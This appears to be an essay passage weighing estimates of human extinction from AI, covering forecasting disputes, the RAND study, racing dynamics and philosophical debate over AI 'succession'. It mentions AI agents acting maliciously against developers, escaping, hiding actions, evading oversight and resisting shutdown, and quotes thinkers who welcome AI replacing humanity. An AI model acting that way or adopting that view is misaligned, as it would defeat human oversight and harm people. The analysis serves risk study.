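Steinhardt worries most about the features that AI shares. He points out that natural selection adapted humans to cooperate in groups of about 150, while AI systems might learn to cooperate in groups of any size. AI might also worsen older dangers by causing political unrest or speeding up the development of engineered germs. He weighs these risks against the good record of earlier technologies and the help AI could give against famine and climate change. He expected AI to add about ten percentage points to the 5% chance that some disaster kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. A disaster of that size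 would leave more than seven billion people alive, so his forecast is not an estimate of extinction risk.

Unlike mammoths, which had no influence over what humans were like, people choose what data to train an AI system on, test how it behaves, and decide whether to release it or switch it off. Domesticated animals may be a better comparison than mammoths, since people have bred them for thousands of years without creating a rival. But no breeder has produced an animal more intelligent than people, so the history of domestication doesn't show what would happen if people built an AI system more intelligent than themselves.

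The fact that humans build AI protects humanity only if the builders can tell what their training has produced and are willing to stop when it goes wrong. Competition makes them less willing to stop. A company that delays a release bears the loss alone while everyone shares the benefit, much as a tree that stays short loses light to its neighbours. But companies and governments, unlike trees, can agree on a limit.

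The record of newcomers also suggests that humans are more likely to lose control to AI than to go extinct. Humans have taken over about half the world's habitable land, but most mammal species still exist, many in smaller numbers and in worse conditions. Freitas-Groff estimated that AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to humans, far above his estimates for extinction. This control would not necessarily be harmful if people still decided what the AI does, but otherwise humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe while people survived, as gorillas do in reserves.

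### Whether any class fits

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that all these comparisons fail. It says the main uncertainties are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it, and that the extinction of animals is no evidence about either.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can estimate how often large ones happen, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has neither a long series of smaller cases nor a reliable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of its extinction risk are therefore guesswork, and that governments should not restrict people's freedom on that basis.

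A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that they can estimate very small risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better, because such rare events hardly affect the score.

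Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. When critics call a risk "negligible", readers can't tell whether they mean one in a hundred or one in a billion. She added that tracking how estimates change is useful even when they are rough. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were still ruling it out.

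That success is encouraging for forecasts about war, but forecasters had many earlier invasions to learn from, and everyone soon found out who was right. It does little to show that anyone can forecast extinction. Hickman makes a stronger point when she says that forecasts can identify warning signs. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised another good objection, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary either.

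Freitas-Groff had answered a related complaint, that people with opposing views just play "reference-class tennis", each answering the other's reference class with a different one. He thinks comparing reference classes is still useful because it shows which comparison someone must accept to reach a very high or very low estimate. Only one of his classes, the large animals that died out after humans arrived, gave a well-founded analogy for a risk above one half.

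Extinction from AI requires several things to happen, and a reference class can be informative about one and useless for another. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone builds a superintelligent AI, and a 10% chance that people then lose control of it. If the AI would then be as deadly to us as humans were to large animals, with a 50% chance of causing our extinction, the overall risk is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 4%. The record of animal extinctions is evidence only for the last number. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that fossils can't be used to predict whether superintelligent AI is coming. The first two numbers have to come from evidence about AI, and taking 50% as the total risk leaves them out.

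### Forecasts from 2022 to 2026

Base rates had little influence on the best-known forecasts of extinction from AI, although professional forecasters usually begin with them. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months estimating such risks and trying to persuade one another. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

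A risk of one in a million per year would come to about 0.008% by 2100. The superforecasters' median was about 50 times as high and the experts' nearly 400 times, so neither group's median was close to the species rate. Narayanan and Kapoor read participants' reasons and found mostly stories, such as AI persuading people to give it control of vital systems, or accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Few participants changed their minds, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to basic differences in worldview.

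Surveys of AI researchers show a similar spread. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered a 2023 question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", giving a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0 to 70%. The question set no deadline and included outcomes that people would survive.

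Individual estimates are even harder to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists probabilities of "doom" ranging from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%, but notes that people often give no time frame and mean different things by the word.

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave somewhat higher answers. This agreement is almost no extra evidence, because the models had probably learned from published human estimates. Nearly a fifth of their explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasts. If people now start quoting the models, the same guesses will look like new evidence.

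Concern rose during 2026. In September, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). About two-thirds of respondents to a poll warned of a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*). In November, Sandle (2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

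Someone who put the risk of extinction at 1% could reasonably want to slow AI down, so wanting a slowdown doesn't imply a high estimate of the risk. The growing worry among people in the field is still some evidence of danger, since many of them have seen recent systems up close. But they also hear one another's warnings, so their views are not fully independent.

### The RAND study

In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to work out how AI could cause human extinction. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widespread. They examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, but not whether it would try.

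The lead author, Michael Vermeer, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, but that his team could not rule it out. They thought nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, but they could not exclude extinction through disease or deliberate changes to the climate. Extinction is hard to cause largely because a disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people, and Vermeer says that a few thousand could eventually restore the population.

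The RAND team concluded that AI would need four things:

- an objective to cause extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

The last requirement closely matches the lesson from predators, which rarely exterminate prey they depend on. The first fits the biological record poorly, because humans drove many species extinct unintentionally, by hunting for food and clearing land. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios his team studied could happen by accident, but he does not describe one in which humans slowly lose land, food and energy to AI systems with other aims. People would be much more likely than mammoths to notice such a loss, but their ability to reverse it would depend on how much control they had already given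 up.

The study gives no probability of extinction. It is reassuring about the routes its three researchers examined, but less so about any they did not think of. It is still more useful than the mammal extinction rate because it identifies conditions we can check.

### How evidence from 2026 should change an estimate

Hickman gives an example of how two people should respond to the same news. One puts the risk from AI at one in a million and the other at 10%. They then learn that a cyberattack using AI has shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance and the second 80%, so the news should surprise the first much more. In Hickman's example, the first person's estimate rises to one in a thousand, and the second's only to 10.2%.

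The principle is right, but the first increase is too large. If you give an event a 1% chance, learning that it has happened can multiply your estimate of any risk by at most 100. Otherwise, the risk from the cases in which the event happens would exceed your whole original estimate. The first person can therefore go no higher than 1 in 10,000. Someone who gave the attack an 80% chance can raise their estimate by at most a quarter, to 12.5%.

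Events in 2026 provide a test of this kind. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports recent cases of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) acting autonomously and maliciously. People who had thought this very unlikely should revise their estimates more than people who had expected it. The mammal extinction rate gave no prediction about AI agents, so anyone who started from that rate needs to ask whether it still describes our situation.

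You can divide your confidence between the two classes. If you give 90% of the weight to the mammal figure of 0.005% and 10% to the newcomer figure of 6.25%, your estimate for 50 years is about 0.6%. If AI agents are three times as likely to act against their developers' wishes when AI resembles a newcomer as when it doesn't, then seeing them do so should raise the weight on the newcomer class from 10% to 25%, and the estimate to about 1.6%. The factor of three is only an illustration, and people will disagree about it, but debating it is more useful than debating how long mammal species last.

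Other evidence should keep the estimate down. Axios notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. That judgement covers only the systems assessed, and AI is improving quickly, so it doesn't contradict Christiano's fear about the near future. When developers catch and stop a misbehaving agent, the case shows both that training can produce such behaviour and that people could still detect and control it that time.

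The evidence for RAND's four requirements is therefore uneven. Cases of agents misbehaving bear mainly on hidden action and, to a lesser extent, on control of outside systems. They provide little evidence about whether an AI would aim at extinction, since an agent can break rules merely to finish a task. AI also still depends on people to run power stations, mines and chip factories. Evidence that machines could run all of these themselves should raise an estimate of extinction risk more than another case of an agent escaping, because machines with that ability would no longer have the dependence that has usually stopped one species from driving another extinct.

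## Whether a human-made extinction would be suicide, accident or succession

If machines that no longer needed people caused human extinction, some would call it suicide because humans built the machines. Others would call it an accident because nobody intended it, and still others would call it a succession because they regard the machines as our children. Each word implies something about who is to blame and how much is lost.

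### Suicide and omnicide

People imagined humanity committing suicide before there were weapons that made it seem possible. In 1844 the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky published "The Last Suicide", a story that Moynihan (2019) summarizes in *Scientific progress could result in human extinction*. A single city covers the Earth, people have destroyed all other species, and resources are running out. A demagogue persuades the unhappy population to end their existence, and they gather all their weapons and blow up the planet. In the 1920s Winston Churchill warned in an essay called "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" that humankind could now "unfailingly accomplish its own extermination" (quoted in *Goliath's Curse*, Luke Kemp's 2025 history of societal collapse).

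Odoevsky's title fits his story because the people who die in it chose to. In a suicide, one agent decides on the act, carries it out and is its victim. A government or a company can make decisions because it has rules for turning its members' opinions into one decision, but humanity has no such rules. If one country's government fired missiles that ended the species, it would be suicide for a few officials and murder for some eight billion other people, as when a pilot deliberately flies an airliner full of passengers into a mountain.

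The Los Angeles Times' *Octogenarian Coined 'Omnicide' During Lifelong Push for Peace* credits the philosopher John Somerville with coining "omnicide" during the Cold War to mean the killing of all humans. Somerville thought it misleading to speak of nuclear "war", because most of the human race had survived every earlier war. He also believed that the superpowers could kill everyone a dozen times over, but the evidence on nuclear war does not support this.

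The new word did not remove the confusion about who kills whom. In *Preventing Omnicide*, the peace campaigner David Krieger (2009) calls omnicide both "suicide for all" and the "genocide of humanity writ large". But in a suicide the killer is also the victim, while in a genocide one group kills another.

Writers also disagree about whether omnicide has to be intentional. The philosopher Émile Torres defines it as the "murder of everyone" in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), whereas *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes killings that nobody intended. The taxonomy's other categories cover killings intended by a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself, but not by humanity as a whole.

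### Everyone or a few

People who write about extinction often say that "we" are endangering ourselves. Schell did so partly because hundreds of millions of people acknowledged the nuclear threat and did nothing about it, and he considered that failure an important part of the danger.

Kemp blames far fewer people. In a BBC article quoted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, he traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all to "secretive, unchecked, power".

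Torres has made a similar charge against the leaders of AI companies. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, argued that such people are not really concerned about the fate of actual humans. This claim about their motives is hard to prove, but their signatures show that they knew of the danger while they were building the technology, so they could not later plead ignorance.

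How much a few people are to blame depends on the danger. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and Sotos counted only two leaders who could end civilization with them. Climate change has billions of contributors, though some contribute far more than others. In *Omnicide*, written during Australia's bushfires, the sociologist Danielle Celermajer (2020) alludes to Davey Moore, a boxer who died after a fight in 1963. In Bob Dylan's song about him, the referee, the crowd and the manager each deny responsibility. Celermajer argues that people can kill everything by carrying on as usual, and that those responsible must still answer for it. A reader asked where the murderous intent was. There may be none, but a factory owner who knowingly poisons a river is to blame for the deaths downstream even if he only wanted to save money.

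The historian E. P. Thompson looked for the cause in institutions. In 1980 he used "exterminism" for the way Cold War societies were heading towards mass killing, though he did not mean the end of all life, as Transcend Media Service's *"Notes on Exterminism" for the Twenty-First-Century Ecology and Peace Movements* (2022) explains. Kemp also looks beyond individual leaders, tracing the competition between companies and countries to basic human psychology and to changes in the environment that let this psychology shape the world. If he is right, the danger has roots in traits that everyone shares, but that does not make everyone responsible, just as we blame people who murder out of jealousy and not everyone who feels jealous.

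It seems fairest to give most of the blame to people who know about a danger and have the power to reduce it. Voters in a nuclear-armed democracy would bear a little of the blame, and children would bear none.

### Four ways to die out

Deliberately killing everyone is the easiest case to judge, because even if the plotters died too, nobody else would have chosen to die. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) considers who might attempt it. Negative utilitarians believe that morality aims to minimize suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that this seems to require a "world-exploder", since nobody can suffer if nobody exists. Torres describes an environmental group, the Gaia Liberation Front, that urged a few radicals to exterminate humanity with engineered germs. Almost everyone else who would welcome human extinction rejects killing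 as a means.

An accidental war is harder to classify. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning that American missiles were on their way. Prospect reports that he thought the warning had an even chance of being real, but he told his commanders it was false because he didn't want to be responsible for a third world war. Light reflecting off a cloud had set off the warning.

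If Petrov had reported an attack and his superiors had fired back, the war would have started by mistake, but they would still have meant to kill millions of Americans. Critch and Tsimerman would therefore class a resulting extinction as intentional. They cite the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who shoots at one person and kills another is guilty of murder. Calling the extinction intentional recognizes the guilt of those who fire, but it puts a general defending his country in the same class as someone who wants everybody dead. "Reckless" would describe the general's act more accurately, because both superpowers kept missiles ready to launch although they knew that their warning systems gave false alarms.

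A race can continue even if every competitor would prefer that they all stopped. Suppose two companies, A and B, are developing a dangerous AI. The risk of extinction is 10% if both race, 5% if only one does and zero if neither does. Each company values surviving level with its rival at 100 points, surviving in the lead at 120, surviving behind at 80, and extinction at zero. Multiplying these values by the chance of survival gives the expected score for company A:

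| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 100 | 76 |
| A races | 114 | 90 |

A does better by racing whether or not B races, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and score 90, although each would have scored 100 if both had stopped. Everyone else faces the same 10% risk but has no move in the game.

Extinction from such a race would be neither suicide nor a pure accident. Neither company wants to die, but both chose to race when they could have sought an enforceable agreement to stop. The trap also depends on the companies scoring extinction at zero points. If they scored it at minus 1,000, each would do better by stopping, regardless of what the other did. A company that understood this and kept racing would have to think the risk was lower, care little about other people's deaths, or believe that its rival would be more dangerous in the lead.

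Agreements about one weapon may not end competition over others. Kemp welcomes the diplomacy that began in the 1980s and cut nuclear stockpiles by about 80%, but notes that it has not prevented new arms races in algorithms and killer drones.

A voluntary end to births comes closest to a decision by the whole species and would require no killing. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children, and its motto is "May we live long and die out". The philosopher David Benatar calls this a dying-extinction, in contrast to a killing-extinction, and considers it the only acceptable kind. Unlike the people in Schell's sterilization case, everyone would have chosen to be childless.

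For human extinction to be suicide, nearly everyone would have to agree to it. Torres cites estimates that a population needs between 150 and 40,000 people to keep enough genetic diversity to survive. Even 40,000 is only one in 200,000 of the people alive today, so a small minority could continue the species if its members lived near one another and kept having children. Humanity might also gradually die out because people have fewer children for private reasons, without anyone having decided on extinction.

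Philosophers disagree about whether a voluntary end to births would be wrong. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that one person's celibacy was harmless but that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Jan Narveson, also a utilitarian, sees nothing bad in such a refusal, because he counts only effects on people who exist or will exist. Benatar worries that the last generation might lead miserable lives, and suggests that having some children might be justified so that the population shrinks in stages.

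### Replacement by AI

Some people deny that replacement by AI would be a true extinction. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec foresaw the human race being "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and said that this would not be oblivion. The Futurist (1999) quotes him as saying that intelligent machines will be "children of our minds", learn our skills, and share our goals and values, though much of the worry about AI is that it may not share them.

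The idea is still popular in Silicon Valley. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a dinner party at which the host told a group of AI workers that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, and that they could upload their consciousness instead.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), thinks that succession is inevitable. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps:

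1. No government or organization gives humanity a unified point of view.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes in four steps that power will pass to AI or to people whom AI has enhanced. The last step, that the most intelligent beings gain power, is the weakest. Carlsmith's example is that chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have no power over them. The first step, that the world has no single government, does not rule out a limit on AI, since countries agreed to protect the ozone layer without one. Even if all four steps are right, they show only that humans would lose power, which could happen without humans dying out.

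Sutton told Patel that some forms of succession could be bad, but he is generally enthusiastic about succession. NUS News reports that he expects superintelligent AI to be an "unalloyed good". In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he called AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". He wants people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that future AIs with human-level abilities will be "literally our descendants". Natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, including very different ones, so he thinks that fighting AIs because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". In a later interview with Daniel Faggella, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he says that whatever comes after us must be adaptive. Bacteria are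 very adaptive, so adaptiveness alone can't make a successor worth having.

Critics have disputed Hanson's use of "descendants" for AIs, for example in the blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024). A reader of Hanson's post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* objected that evolutionary biologists use the word for biological offspring, and that Hanson had not explained why anyone should care about having AI descendants. Natural selection favours care for children because they carry copies of their parents' genes. An AI carries none, so putting human children before machines is not an evolutionary mistake in this sense.

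Hanson could reply that AI systems inherit our culture, since they learn from human writing. People love adopted children who share none of their genes, and leave them their property. Sutton similarly told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to see AIs as our offspring. But adoption does not give a child the right to drive its parents out of their house. Patel objected that kinship alone would not make him comfortable with a transfer of power, because the Nazis were human too. He would want to give AI good values first, as parents try to do with their children.

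Definitions can also hide the disagreement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Torres points out that, under this definition, an AI that killed every member of *Homo sapiens* would not have caused human extinction, because the AI would count as humanity. Greaves and William MacAskill also count non-biological descendants as human if they have at least comparable moral status. Two people can therefore agree that we should prevent human extinction while one works to replace our species. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, Torres regards support for such a replacement as a preference for extinction and attributes it to many leaders in Silicon Valley.

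### The comparison with pseudoextinction

Succession sounds harmless if we compare it to pseudoextinction, in which one species gradually evolves into another and nobody has to die early or go childless to make way for the new species.

The comparison is reasonable if people gradually change themselves. Moravec imagined replacing every part of the body with an artificial substitute, down to the neurons. If everyone wanted this and it preserved their minds, the old species would disappear without anyone being killed or displaced.

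The evolution of one species into another is a poor comparison for AI systems that live alongside humans and take their place. When rats reach an island and eat a bird species to extinction, the birds' lineage ends and another species takes over the island. The human lineage would end too, although human culture might survive in the machines, whereas the birds pass no culture on to the rats.

One of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios shows how the same events could look like succession or omnicide. People befriend robots and give them legal rights. The robots eventually outnumber humans as workers, consumers and voters, and cover farmland with solar panels because that pays better than growing food. Most of the remaining people starve, although no one set out to kill humanity. Someone who thought of the robots as our children could have welcomed every step before the famine.

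### From natural to acceptable

The Futurist reports that Moravec sees it as natural that robots will surpass us. People can easily conclude from this that we should accept it. The philosopher John Stuart Mill attacked this kind of reasoning in his essay "Nature", published posthumously in 1874.

Mill distinguished two meanings of "nature". It can mean everything that happens, including whatever people do. In this sense it is pointless to tell people to follow nature, because they cannot do anything else. An AI killing everyone would be natural, and so would an engineer switching it off before it could. Nature can also mean whatever happens without human intervention. AI is not natural in this sense, so its defenders cannot justify it by appealing to nature.

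Mill thought it would be irrational to follow nature in the second sense, because every useful human action, from draining a marsh to curing a disease, changes what would otherwise have happened. He also thought it would be immoral, because nature kills every living thing, often after long suffering. He wrote that the acts for which we hang or imprison people are "nature's every day performances". Human extinction from an asteroid impact would be natural, and we would still be right to prevent it.

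Natural processes produced everything we value, including our own minds, but they also produced smallpox. We therefore need some other standard to decide which of their products to keep, and we can apply that standard directly to the end of humanity. Hanson's appeal to natural selection has the same weakness as the argument that natural processes deserve respect because of what they produced. Selection can drive a population extinct, as the models of evolutionary suicide show, so its direction doesn't tell us what we should want.

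Another version of the argument starts from the fact that humanity will die out some day. In a 2023 book about people who welcome the end of humanity, the critic Adam Kirsch found this "logic of impermanence" hard to refute. Charles Rubin replied in *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, published in The New Atlantis, that the fact that every person will die does not justify suicide or homicide.

The number of extinct species makes no difference to this reply. Even if the fossil record showed that species almost never die out, a government that released a germ and killed everyone would be just as guilty. The extinction rate affects the size of the loss, as in Sagan's estimate of future lives, but a high rate would not turn the loss into a gain. How often a particular system fails matters more for judging blame, because a government is more at fault for trusting a warning system that it knows often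 gives false alarms.

### If something better follows

A stronger reason for accepting replacement is that our successors might have better lives. Sutton told Patel that the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Some philosophers judge outcomes by the total well-being they contain. Torres cites an estimate that the universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. If their lives were good, their total well-being could far outweigh the loss of eight billion humans.

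But we need not die out for happy digital minds to exist. If there is room for both, the prospect of such minds is a reason to create them but not to remove us. Nobody yet knows whether AI systems can have experiences. If they can't, a galaxy full of them would contain no well-being. Most people also think it wrong to kill someone to make room for a happier person, even if total well-being would rise.

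Others think the world would be better with no successors. Some environmentalists want humans to disappear for the sake of the rest of life, and Benatar thinks an end to human suffering would be good in itself. Rubin replies to the environmentalists that nobody would be left to appreciate the restored Earth, and that other species would lose the only species that might be able to deflect an asteroid. The first point is weaker, because a healthy forest could be good for the animals in it even if nobody admired it.

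Sutton says that change should be voluntary and not imposed on others. This is hard to reconcile with the first step of his argument, that humanity has no unified point of view, because without one humanity cannot volunteer to be replaced. Individuals could agree to upload or alter themselves, but they could not consent for people who refused.
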